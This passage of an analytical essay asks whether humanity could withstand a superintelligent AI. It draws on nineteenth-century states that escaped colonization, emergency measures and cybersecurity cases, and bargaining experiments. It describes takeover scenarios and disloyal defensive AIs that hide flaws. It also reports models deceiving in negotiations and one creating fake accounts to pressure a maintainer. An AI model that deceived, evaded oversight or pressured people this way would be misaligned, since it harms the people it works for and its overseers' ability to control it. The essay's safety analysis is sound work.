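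Data from 37 countries and colonies fit this quite well. In Japan, a match one standard deviation closer was associated with export growth 12 percentage points a year faster between the early 1880s and the late 1900s. In places that spoke one of the four main technical languages, it was associated with growth slightly under 1 point faster, and elsewhere with growth 7 points slower. Japan's advantage appeared only after about 1890, once the books existed.

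The timing test compares two periods in one country, so anything else that began to help the same industries around 1890 could produce the same pattern. The study also measures exports, and a country can be good at exporting cotton yarn without being able to repel an invasion.

Japan industrialized too late for industry to explain why nobody conquered it in the 1860s. It was still a poor farming country for thirty years after Perry arrived. Manufactured goods made up only about a quarter of its exports until 1883, then rose to around 60 percent by 1896. A better explanation is that the Western powers mainly wanted trade with Japan, which the treaties had already given them.

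### Why China's reforms fell short

Many rulers and officials wanted to modernize. A review of Peer Vries's *Averting a Great Divergence* gives the example of Li Hongzhang, a leading Chinese official. After losing two wars to European powers, Qing China launched its Self-Strengthening Movement in 1861 and built arsenals, shipyards and language schools. But it mostly copied military technology and left other institutions alone. Conservative officials called the reformers traitors, and in 1877 the authorities tore up the country's first working railway amid local unrest. Japan defeated China in 1894–95. The court finally announced Japanese-style reforms in the 1900s, but the provincial assemblies it created helped to overthrow it.

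*Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018) attributes the difference to size rather than culture or competence. In its model, a country is a line, and a government's power fades with distance from its base. If enemies threaten only one end, a single government works best, because it can use taxes from the whole line to defend that end. If they threaten both ends, a small country still does best with one government, which can reach everywhere and therefore push through unpopular reforms. A large country can't adequately defend both ends from one base, so it does better to divide the job between regional authorities, but that leaves the middle weakly governed and makes reform harder.

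In a numerical example, Japan has a length of 2 and China a length of 18. A divided Japan runs out of money once the threat at each end exceeds 1.6, but a united Japan runs out only above 6.8. A united China, which already faces a threat of 20 from inland Asia, runs out of money once a new threat from the sea exceeds 1.6.

Koyama and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate a theory, so the example isn't a statistical test. The theory also needs a lower limit on size, because Korea and Vietnam were smaller than Japan and lost their independence. Siam doesn't fit that part of the theory, since it had fewer people than either and stayed independent. Still, the model shows how a greater threat can divide a large society instead of uniting it. Humanity would be a very large society with threats on every side, though modern communications make distance matter much less to governments.

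### Siam and Ethiopia

King Mongkut of Siam, now Thailand, made concessions early. In the Bowring Treaty of 1855, he let British merchants trade freely, limited import duties to 3 percent and exempted British subjects from Siamese courts. His son Chulalongkorn, who reigned from 1868 to 1910, hired foreign advisers, organized ministries on European lines and gradually replaced hereditary provincial rulers with salaried officials.

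These reforms did not stop France. In July 1893 two French gunboats forced their way past the fort at the mouth of the Chao Phraya river and anchored at Bangkok. Siam had hoped for British help, but Britain advised it to give in, and it surrendered its claims east of the Mekong, including most of present-day Laos. But Britain wanted a buffer between its colonies and France's, and in 1896 the two powers agreed to keep their armies out of the Chao Phraya basin. Siam ceded more land to France in 1904 and 1907 and to Britain in 1909. By then it had lost nearly half the territory it once claimed, although it had controlled much of that land only loosely. The reforms made Siam a state that others could deal with, but it probably owed its survival at least as much to its location.

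Ethiopia relied more on imported weapons. Menelik II, who became emperor in 1889, got rifles and cannon from France, Russia and Italy. In May 1889 he signed the Treaty of Wuchale with Italy. The Amharic text allowed him to conduct foreign relations through the Italian government, but the Italian text required him to, so Italy claimed Ethiopia as a protectorate. Menelik rejected the claim and renounced the treaty, but he kept the weapons.

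Italy then tried force. At Adwa on 1 March 1896, some 17,000 soldiers under Italian command, many of them Eritreans, fought an Ethiopian army of roughly 100,000, most of whom had firearms. Around 6,000 soldiers on the Italian side died. The Italian government fell, and its successor recognized Ethiopia's independence that October.

Ethiopia had bought modern weapons but had not learned to make them. When Mussolini invaded in October 1935, Ethiopia had hardly any working aircraft, while Italy had mustard gas and hundreds of aircraft. Several governments had refused to sell arms to either side, which hurt Ethiopia far more because Italy made its own. The League of Nations, of which Ethiopia was a member, imposed sanctions on Italy that left out oil. Italian troops took the capital in May 1936 and stayed until British and Ethiopian forces drove them out in 1941.

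### Egypt, Madagascar and Hawaii

A state that is catching up can provoke an attack before it is strong enough to withstand one, as Egypt did. Muhammad Ali, who ruled Egypt from 1805 to 1848 as the Ottoman sultan's nominal governor, was perhaps the most ambitious early modernizer. He built textile mills and arms factories, conscripted peasants and twice routed the sultan's army. His success alarmed the European powers. In 1840 Britain and its allies forced him out of Syria, and the settlement that followed limited his army to 18,000 men, so his factories lost their main customer. Later rulers borrowed heavily from Europeans, and Britain occupied Egypt in 1882.

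In Madagascar, a shipwrecked Frenchman named Jean Laborde built works that made cannon and muskets for the queen. The works depended on forced labour, and the workers wrecked them after she expelled him in 1857. The kingdom also looked to Britain for protection against France, until Britain accepted a French protectorate in 1890 in return for French acceptance of British control of Zanzibar. French troops took the capital in 1895, in a campaign in which disease killed thousands of them and the Malagasy army killed only a few dozen.

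Hawaii modernized its laws more than its army. It adopted a written constitution in 1840, and Britain and France recognized its independence in 1843. It also had high literacy and treaties with the major powers. But imported diseases killed most of the native population, and foreign sugar planters came to dominate the economy. In January 1893, after about 160 American sailors and marines landed, a group of mainly American and European residents overthrew Queen Liliuokalani. The United States annexed the islands five years later.

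| State | Clear warning | Decisive test | Years between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Perry's ships, 1853 | War with Russia, 1904 | 51 | Victory |
| Siam | Bowring Treaty, 1855 | French gunboats, 1893 | 38 | Independence, with heavy losses of territory |
| Ethiopia | British expedition, 1868 | Adwa, 1896 | 28 | Victory, then conquest in 1936 |
| Qing China | Defeat by Britain, 1842 | War with Japan, 1894 | 52 | Defeat, though never wholly colonized |
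| Egypt | French invasion, 1798 | European intervention, 1840 | 42 | Forced disarmament, then occupation in 1882 |
| Madagascar | Anglo-French attack, 1845 | French invasion, 1895 | 50 | French colony |
| Hawaii | Brief British seizure, 1843 | Overthrow of the queen, 1893 | 50 | American annexation |

The starting dates are debatable, but the states that failed clearly had about as much time as those that succeeded. Pseudoerasmus (2014), in *State Capacity & the Sino-Japanese Divergence*, adds the Ottoman Empire and Iran to the list of reformers and concludes that only Japan transformed its institutions, imported Western technology and kept its economy growing. Economists also know little about which policies worked. Juhász and Steinwender, in *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence*, find that states tried a vast variety of measures to promote industry, but few studies have evaluated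 them.

### Who escaped colonization

A few case studies can easily mislead, so a larger sample helps. Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein (2012), in *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization*, studied 111 present-day countries outside Europe. By their count, Western European powers colonized 92 of them but not the other 19. Even fewer escaped colonial rule altogether, because Russia ruled seven of the 19 for long periods and Japan ruled two.

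Ertan and colleagues tried to predict which countries Europeans would colonize from much earlier conditions. Countries were less likely to become colonies if they had adopted agriculture earlier, had a longer history of statehood or used more advanced technology in 1500, and also if they were farther from Europe or the equator. Together, these factors account for over half of the variation in who became a colony, and early development alone accounts for about a quarter. The published version, *Who was colonized and when?* (Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman, 2016), reports that the result for early development holds up well under different methods, while the results for geography and disease depend more on which countries are included.

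The study suggests that a country's chances of avoiding conquest depended heavily on advantages its rulers had inherited, though it doesn't measure nineteenth-century reforms and so can't show how much they helped. Japan had a long history of statehood, and an ocean lay between it and most of its potential conquerors. Humans would likewise do best against a superintelligence if they already had strong institutions and defences when it appeared.

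### Whether the same conditions would hold against an AI

Japan, Siam and Ethiopia benefited from having decades to modernize, technology they could buy and understand, rivalry among the great powers, and opponents with limited aims. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, a forum comment written partly with AI in mind, lists similar advantages and adds the ability to make one's leverage obvious. Its example is the Māori of New Zealand, who quickly acquired guns, built sophisticated forts and sometimes held off larger British forces. They got a treaty and more recognition than Aboriginal Australians did, but lost the vast majority of their land.

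Time helped these states partly because the technology they were trying to adopt advanced slowly. Juhász and colleagues cite an estimate that countries on average adopt a technology 45 years after its invention, and the patents they link to Japan's growth were decades old when Japan began to industrialize. Suppose a follower always stays 20 years behind the leader. If the leader's capability doubles every 30 years, the follower has about 63 percent of it, which might be enough to deter an invasion. If it doubles every year, the follower has about a millionth. These growth rates are only illustrations, but they show why the reforms that saved Japan could be useless against an AI that keeps improving. To keep up, people would have to copy its advances almost as fast as it made them.

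They would also need access to those advances. Europeans sold Menelik rifles and published manuals on cotton spinning because they made money from it. A misaligned AI would have little reason to publish its best ideas, and nobody else could sell them. Vinding may be right that humans could understand such an AI's technology in general terms, but Japanese mill owners needed manuals that covered everything from the size of the building to the maintenance of each machine. People might get such detailed explanations from AI systems they trusted, but they would then depend on tools they couldn't fully check. Technical defence against advanced AI would have to solve that problem first.

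Playing rivals off against each other could still work among human governments. Forethought, a research organization, expects American companies to build superintelligence, and advises middle powers such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to take advantage of America's need for their help against China. That is close to what Menelik did. The strategy would work with superintelligent AIs only if at least two of them had conflicting goals and one of those stood to gain from human independence. Even then, the AIs might prefer a deal with each other, as Britain and France did over Madagascar.

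Limited aims on the stronger side are the hardest condition to count on. France could probably have taken all of Siam, but it left the Chao Phraya basin alone because that land wasn't worth a quarrel with Britain. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for AI risk, argues that an AI with almost any goal would seek more energy, computing power and security, and would try to keep anyone from shutting it down. If so, its aims would have no natural limit.

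This argument shows that an AI would find more power useful, but not that it would do anything to get it. Italy wanted all of Ethiopia in 1896 but gave up because the war was no longer worth fighting. Humans might deter an AI in the same way for a while. But Italy came back 40 years later with aircraft and poison gas, when conquest had become much easier, and it could become easier for an improving AI far sooner.

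After Adwa, Menelik could not stop Italian engineers from developing better weapons. People do have some control over how fast AI improves, for as long as it needs their laboratories, chips and electricity. If they deterred a dangerous AI but let it keep improving, they would probably be conquered later, as Ethiopia was in 1936. The best use of the time they had gained would be to shut the AI down or stop its development while they still could.

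## Defensive tools against advanced AI

Humans can build alarms, locks and shutdown systems that work while everyone is asleep. When a programmer repairs a flaw in a widely used program, millions of computers can install the repair within hours. Apes have nothing like this. A gorilla that breaks a snare protects only its own group, and only until the poacher sets another. But an advanced AI would understand human tools and could look for ways past them.

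### Emergency measures

RAND, an American think tank known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published two studies in 2025 that bear on how well people could defend themselves. In the first, researchers examined whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or deliberate heating of the climate. They found this possible but extremely difficult, and considered pandemics the greatest danger, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. People are numerous and live almost everywhere. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of 8 billion people would still leave 800,000.

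Michael Vermeer, who worked on the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that an AI would need to have extinction as a goal, control the necessary weapons or factories, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep running without people. Defenders could therefore prevent extinction by denying the AI any one of these. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI in control of humanity could take as long as it liked, and could order some people to kill the others. That seems right, and even if 800,000 people survived, they would have no more say in their future than gorillas do.

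*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three ways to stop a dangerous AI that has already spread around the world. Vermeer chose options that one government could in principle carry out quickly and alone.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, because the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics and power lines. In 1962 an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away. A pulse from that height reaches the ground only within about 2,200 kilometres, so it would take at least ten explosions to cover the inhabited continents. Water pumps, hospitals and food deliveries would fail along with the power grid, while a shielded data centre with its own generators might keep running.

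Another option is to shut down the internet. It has no central switch. Tens of thousands of separate networks exchange information about which addresses they can reach, and their operators would have to withdraw this information. Facebook did so by mistake in October 2021 and disappeared from the internet for about six hours, while its engineers had trouble getting into the company's buildings. A global shutdown would stop most electronic payments and cut the people fighting the AI off from one another. It would slow the AI's spread but leave existing copies running.

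The last option is to release a specialized AI, which 112.ua's *Rand Corporation on the AI disaster response plan* calls a "hunter-killer", to destroy the dangerous one. This might do the least damage if it worked, but people would be letting a second powerful AI into their networks.

None of the three is reliable, and all could do enormous collateral damage, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025). A government would also hesitate to use a measure that might kill many of its own citizens, and the AI could spread further during the delay.

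Officials would first have to find out what was attacking them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack. They didn't learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible until the second round, set about a week later (RAND). They considered correct attribution essential for shaping the international response. In a real crisis, a government might spend that week preparing to retaliate against a rival state.

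### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Most digital defence consists of finding and repairing flaws. PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency repairs for two flaws that could let a stranger run commands on a website's server. In one of them, a request that used up PHP's memory at a particular moment could leave half-finished data that PHP would later treat as valid.

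PHP's developers had known about part of the problem for two years, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). One of them saw the first signs in 2024 while fixing something else, but nobody could turn the problem into an attack at the time. Every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other software, and the small security team decided by consensus, so the work kept stalling. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

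On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an audit under an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted models. Twelve days later, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, Calif researcher Ryan Austin reported a working attack that the firm had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day, and the security company Wiz sent in related findings on 24 August. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Austin steered the model with his knowledge of earlier PHP bugs.

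The repair took 71 days from Austin's report, although the foundation made it the top priority and people eventually worked around the clock. Secrecy failed shortly before the end, when the flaws' official identification numbers began circulating online, Calif published a video of the attack by mistake, and another company released repaired software more than six hours early. Anyone could then compare the old and new versions to work out what had changed. Governments and media organizations took websites offline as a precaution.

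The damage was much less than people had feared. *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (GreyNoise, 2026) counted 209,276 attempted attacks on GreyNoise's decoy servers in the first week, two of which succeeded. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) concludes that defenders largely averted a wave of mass hacks. But hackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network with ties to the US government (Corvin, 2026, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*). *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asks whether the industry overreacted, which is as hard to settle as the same question about the year 2000 bug.

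A hostile finder would have kept quiet in August, and the 71 days of repair work would have started only when someone noticed break-ins or found the flaw independently. That might not have taken long, since three teams reported the problem within two weeks. But in two weeks an AI could break into many servers and leave itself other ways back in, so repairing PHP would no longer keep it out. Someone may have known about the flaw early, because Amazon's decoy servers recorded an apparent attempt to exploit it on 17 October, three days before the first leak. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of it.

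### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they write that their researchers made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods and the dates of discovery. They say there is no immediate threat to the public. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) points out that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or said whether the findings weaken them or break them completely.

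Luckily, a replacement was ready. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could break the most common public-key systems. NIST, the US standards agency, began a search for "post-quantum" alternatives in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer that large, but the new standards use different mathematics and don't share the newly found weaknesses, so preparing for quantum computers also gave people some protection against this danger.

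On 2 December, the National Security Agency urged a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) lists eight large companies that supported the call, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. So even the companies that found the weaknesses need months to protect themselves, and most organizations will probably need longer.

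The new standards might not last either. Anthropic had just published separate results on the mathematics behind some of them. Johnson reports that this mathematics may be weaker than expected, though not by enough to make anyone abandon the standards.

An attacker who made this discovery could have done more lasting harm than with PHP. Breaking into a server can leave traces, but decrypting a copied message on one's own computer leaves none. Britain read messages from Germany's Enigma machine for much of the Second World War, while German investigators repeatedly concluded that the machine was secure. An AI in Britain's position could read governments' plans for stopping it. New cryptography would protect later messages but not those the AI had already copied.

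### The balance between attack and defence

A defender has to repair every flaw in a system because an attacker needs only one to get in. Suppose a system has 100 flaws. The attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding each one, and the defender has an independent 90 percent chance of repairing it first. Each flaw then has a 1 percent chance of letting the attacker in, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. The table gives this chance for other cases.

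| Flaws the defender repairs first | Attacker finds 10% | Attacker finds 50% | Attacker finds all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A defender who repairs nearly every flaw can do well even against an attacker who finds them all. This is why it makes sense to give defenders the best tools first, as OpenAI did with PHP. If attackers later get the same tools, they will mostly find flaws that defenders have already repaired, so their chances of success will be lower than in the table. A superintelligence would be a harder opponent because it could find flaws that no human tool had detected.

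Defenders can also place several barriers in a row. If an attacker has a 39 percent chance of passing each of three independent barriers, it has only a 6 percent chance of passing them all. But the barriers are not independent if one employee can open all three and the attacker is good at persuasion.

Early access is useful only if flaws are fixed in time. Sandle (2026), in *PHP2Shell exposes cybersecurity’s new AI paradox*, argues that finding flaws is becoming easier than fixing them. Between July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every fix. In November the team fixed seven more critical flaws, including one that it had only partly fixed in October (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical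 RCE Vulnerabilities*). Many website owners are also slow to install fixes. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

Warning more defenders in advance lets them prepare but makes leaks more likely. Under a plan OpenAI published after the PHP repairs, a program's maintainers decide who hears about a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*).

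### Whether the tools would be loyal

The strongest defensive tools are advanced AIs, so a defence built on them works only if they are loyal. An AI that is good at finding security flaws can use that skill to attack as well as defend. For example, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a security test.

A disloyal AI could do harm just by reporting 99 flaws and keeping quiet about one. Its users couldn't tell whether it had missed the last flaw or hidden it, and they would probably trust it more because of the 99 it reported. The danger grows as people hand over more of the repair work to keep up with the number of reports. It is greatest with a hunter-killer AI, which would need access to much of the world's computing and would have to beat an opponent that developers might have built in much the same way.

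A misaligned AI might have the same trouble with its own tools. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a hypothetical AI that considers designing a successor too risky because it can't be sure the successor would share its goals. This could hold back an AI of roughly human ability, but a superintelligence would be more likely to solve the problem.

### Weaker tools that people can check

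Defenders may not need the most capable AI. As Barak and Edelman argue, people can use AI for short-term tasks and judge the results on their merits. If a model reports a way to break into a server, engineers can try it on a test machine to see whether it works. They can therefore use reports from a model they don't trust, as long as they don't treat a lack of reports as proof that a program is safe.

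Mathematical proof can provide some of the missing assurance. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that the code of seL4, the small core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took around 20 person-years. AI could greatly reduce the work such proofs take, and people could safely use even a disloyal AI to write them, because a simple program checks every step. But a proof doesn't cover mistakes in the specification, faults in the processor or an employee who gives away a password. Most of the important programs are also much larger than seL4.

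People also have less to fear from more specialized systems. A program that only looks for unusual network traffic doesn't need to understand politics or persuade anyone. Such systems may well be enough to defend against criminals, and against an AI only somewhat more capable than they are.

The cryptographic discoveries are evidence that weaker defensive tools wouldn't be enough against a superintelligence, because they can't repair flaws they can't find. The weaknesses had always been there, but cryptographers had apparently missed them until much more capable models became available.

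People can still limit the damage from flaws they don't know about. They can keep essential equipment off the internet and avoid relying on any single system. For example, many websites already combine an older form of cryptography with a post-quantum one. An attacker has to break both to read the traffic, so users are protected even if one of the two has an unknown flaw.

Such precautions would be very useful even if AI developers solved misalignment. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defences able to stop a hostile superintelligence would also stop one that obeyed a criminal, a rogue state or a company trying to seize power. No existing defence comes close to that standard, and people would have to build one that meets it before the AI it was meant to stop could interfere.

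## How AI systems bargain with people and with each other

Negotiation is easier to test than most of the abilities in the objection, because researchers can have people and AI systems bargain over the same thing and count what each side gets. In experiments with models from 2025 and early 2026, the best systems did about as well as capable people, and better than them at haggling over a price. In published tests, the strongest models of late 2026 seem to have bargained only with other models.

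### From Cicero to *Cooperate to Compete*

In 2022 Meta's program Cicero reached human level at Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances in private conversations. According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Cicero combined a language model with a planning system. It inferred from the conversations what other players believed and intended, then wrote messages that served its own plans. Meta entered it in an anonymous online league, where it played 40 games against 82 people. It scored more than twice their average and ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game.

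Cicero may have won more through good moves than through good deals. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cooperate to Compete* that Diplomacy is so complex that planning matters more than coordination with other players. They designed a simpler conquest game in which deals count for more. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions. The first to do so wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border. Once a turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages with one opponent, and players can also send troops to strengthen each other. No rule enforces their agreements. Deals matter in this game. An AI player's win rate fell from 22.2 percent to 12.3 percent when it could not negotiate.

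Forty students and faculty members played 82 games, each against three AI opponents. The opponents came from six models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 Mini and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast. O'Neill and colleagues then ran two sets of games among AIs alone from the same starting positions. The first used a random mix of the six models, and the second tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best players.

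| | Humans | Mix of six models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Separate agreements per deal | 1.52 | 2.25 | 1.97 |
| Promises to send troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

Humans won significantly more often than the mix of models, and not significantly less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro. They walked away from more negotiations and made simpler deals that rarely committed them to help an opponent. They also broke their word significantly more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

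Much of this advantage came from habits that a model can adopt on instruction. Telling the AI players to demand better terms raised their win rate from 22.2 to 30.9 percent, and telling them to deceive raised it to 32.7 percent. A model can also win without taking a hard line. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted deals even more readily than the weaker models and still won twice as often. Judging by its private reasoning, it also sent deceptive messages in 31 percent of its negotiations, compared with 20 percent for the mix.

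### Similar gains from different conduct

Older language models were accommodating too. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then gave the same starting positions to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024. Every player valued a green chip at 50 cents but had private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. If one player values blue chips at 20 cents and another at 90, each blue chip the first sells to the second for green chips creates 70 cents for them to share.

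A third kind of player was a program written for this game. It used Bayesian reasoning, revising its estimates of the other players' values each time they accepted or refused a trade. It then proposed the trade with the largest expected gain for itself. Groups of these programs achieved 74 to 80 percent of the greatest possible total gain, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o achieved 54 to 69 percent, and Gemini achieved 42 to 45 percent.

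People and GPT-4o got similar results in different ways. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, which fits ordinary ideas of fairness. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and other models readily accepted. The Bayesian programs asked for more than they offered and were often refused.

Each kind of player faced only its own kind, so the experiment can't show who would win a mixed game. An accommodating model does well enough among other accommodating models, but it might concede most of the gains to a greedy program. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) supports that suspicion, reporting that its two strongest purpose-built negotiating programs beat language models in 32 of 36 comparisons and lost none. This weakness may not last, because those language models were fairly small, with at most 70 billion parameters,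 and a more capable AI could write or run such a program itself.

### Haggling with business students

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had people negotiate against GPT-5. The people were students at the end of a negotiation course at an American business school, and earlier research had found that such students negotiate about as well as professionals. The researchers measured how much each side gained over its disagreement point, which is what it gets if bargaining fails.

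When the only issue was the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3 percent of the total gain. In a job negotiation with several issues, the students took 53.8 percent, a lead that could be due to chance. A semester of training and recent coaching for that kind of negotiation had brought them roughly level with GPT-5, a 2025 model that had extra software to help it plan.

Zhu and colleagues also had models negotiate with one another, and those that lied more than their opponents tended to get slightly more of the gain. A difference of one standard deviation in lying was associated with about 1.9 percentage points more. Lying was often more common when price was the only issue, probably because the other side can't check a claim about costs or a rival offer. OpenAI's o4-mini-high lied in 6 percent of negotiations over several issues and 47 percent of those over price alone.

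### Stronger models against weaker ones

The clearest test of whether a better negotiator exploits a worse one is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees without consulting them once trading began. In two of four parallel markets, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

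The people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 among people with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. This was a small pilot among employees of the company that makes the models, but if the finding holds more widely, people can't rely on their sense of fairness to detect when a smarter party is taking advantage of them.

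Unlike in the conquest game, instructions to bargain hard made no significant difference in this market. Model quality mattered more. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) compared six versions of one model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and also found that larger models haggled better.

The newest evidence suggests that greater ability helps much less in bargaining than in chess. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) had 39 models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, play ten games against one another, with results up to November 2026. In the bargaining game, two models divide a set of items without knowing what the items are worth to the other side, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Gemini 4 Carbon came first in both bargaining and chess. The percentages below are calculated from the rating gaps with the standard Elo formula,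 in which a lead of d points gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) and a draw counts as half a win.

| | Chess | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best and worst models | 1,648 points | 317 points |
| Best model's expected score against the worst | Over 99.9% | 86% |
| Best model's expected score against the middle-ranked model | 99% | 68% |

Ratings varied less in bargaining than in any of the other nine games. General ability was also an imperfect guide to bargaining skill: Claude Opus 5 ranked eighth overall but thirtieth at bargaining. Both findings help the objection, which depends on a contest with a superintelligence being different from chess. However, the ratings reflect only who came out ahead, not by how much, and even a poor negotiator in this game can refuse a terrible offer.

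Plomecka and colleagues tested no people, so nobody knows where humans would fall on this scale. GPT-5.2, a slightly later version of GPT-5, the model that bargained better than the business students, ranked 35th of 39. The best current models would therefore probably do better against people than GPT-5 did.

A stronger negotiator may find deals that a weaker one would miss, so the other side doesn't necessarily end up worse off. In the supply-chain negotiations studied in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the most capable models achieved 98.9 percent of the possible joint gain, and the least capable achieved 91.0 percent. How the two sides split the gain depended on which company's models were bargaining and how patient they were.

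### The power to refuse

A weaker party can also protect itself by saying no. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) paired 15 AI agents in 1,049 games. One agent held $100 and was told to keep as much as possible, and the other asked it to give to a cause. Which agent held the money explained 47 percent of the variation in the amount given, while which agent asked explained 2 percent. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22 and 4 percent.

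The holders that lost least were generally those that refused the first request, and training could create or remove this habit. One small model gave away 12 percent of its money before training on persuasive dialogues that contained almost no refusals, and 84 percent afterward. Another model's losses fell from 95 percent to 1 percent after it learned to imitate two holders that never lost.

These results suggest that the better persuader does not always win. A party that follows a simple rule without exception can hold out against clever arguments, much as a driver who visibly commits to going straight can beat a smarter one in the game of Chicken. But Sadab and colleagues told the askers not to threaten, coerce or deceive, and the holders needed nothing from the askers. People will often want what an advanced AI offers, such as a cure or a military advantage, so refusing everything would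 mean giving up those benefits and would be hard to maintain.

Current models also fail to use some of the bargaining skill they have. According to *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), they mostly recognize what the other side values but don't consistently use that knowledge to get better terms. Sometimes the better-informed side made concessions for less in return. Training that rewards the outcome of a whole negotiation might fix this, so the weakness is poor evidence of how a superintelligence would bargain.

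### People with AI negotiators

Barak and Edelman expect people who face a powerful AI to have AI tools of their own. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) tested this kind of help with 243 people who played bargaining games in groups of three. Depending on the game, players could let an AI advise them, coach them or act for them. The AI's proposals produced larger joint gains than the players' own. But players who could edit or ignore the advice often did, and so lost much of the benefit and did worse than players who handed over the decision.

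People negotiating with a superior AI would get the best terms by letting their own AI decide, but only if it was loyal to them. They would have trouble checking its loyalty, just as they would with defensive tools. If they insisted on approving every move, they would keep control but bargain less well.

### What players could not do

All these experiments measure skill under fixed rules. GPT-5 could try to talk the business students into a worse price, but it couldn't change what they would get by walking away. The agents that asked for money couldn't simply take it. The conquest game comes closest to a real struggle for power, because players can lie, betray allies and attack them, but everyone has the same kinds of moves, and dice decide the battles.

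A superintelligence might be able to abandon the rules of these games, and scores from the games can't predict whether it would. An AI that negotiates politely when it can gain only by making a deal could behave differently if it could get more by force or theft. Its choice would depend on what each option was worth to it, and bargaining theory studies such choices.

In July 2026, in a test with fewer restrictions by the UK AI Security Institute, a model created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer. Players in *Cooperate to Compete* couldn't have done anything similar, because they all know the game has exactly four players. A single incident can't show how often models would behave this way. But fake accounts could let one AI pose as a coalition, and people might give in to what looked like many separate parties when they would have refused one.

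## Why a much stronger party might still bargain

Even a side that is almost sure to win loses something by fighting. An AI that could take everything humans own might therefore do better to leave them part of it in exchange for not resisting. The size of that part depends on how likely the AI is to win and how much it would lose by fighting.

### The price of an easy victory

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when both sides know that war is costly. Since war destroys things, there should always be some division of the prize that both prefer to fighting. In his example, two players can share $100 however they agree, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each player (0.5 × $100 − $20), so both do better under any division that gives each of them more than $30.

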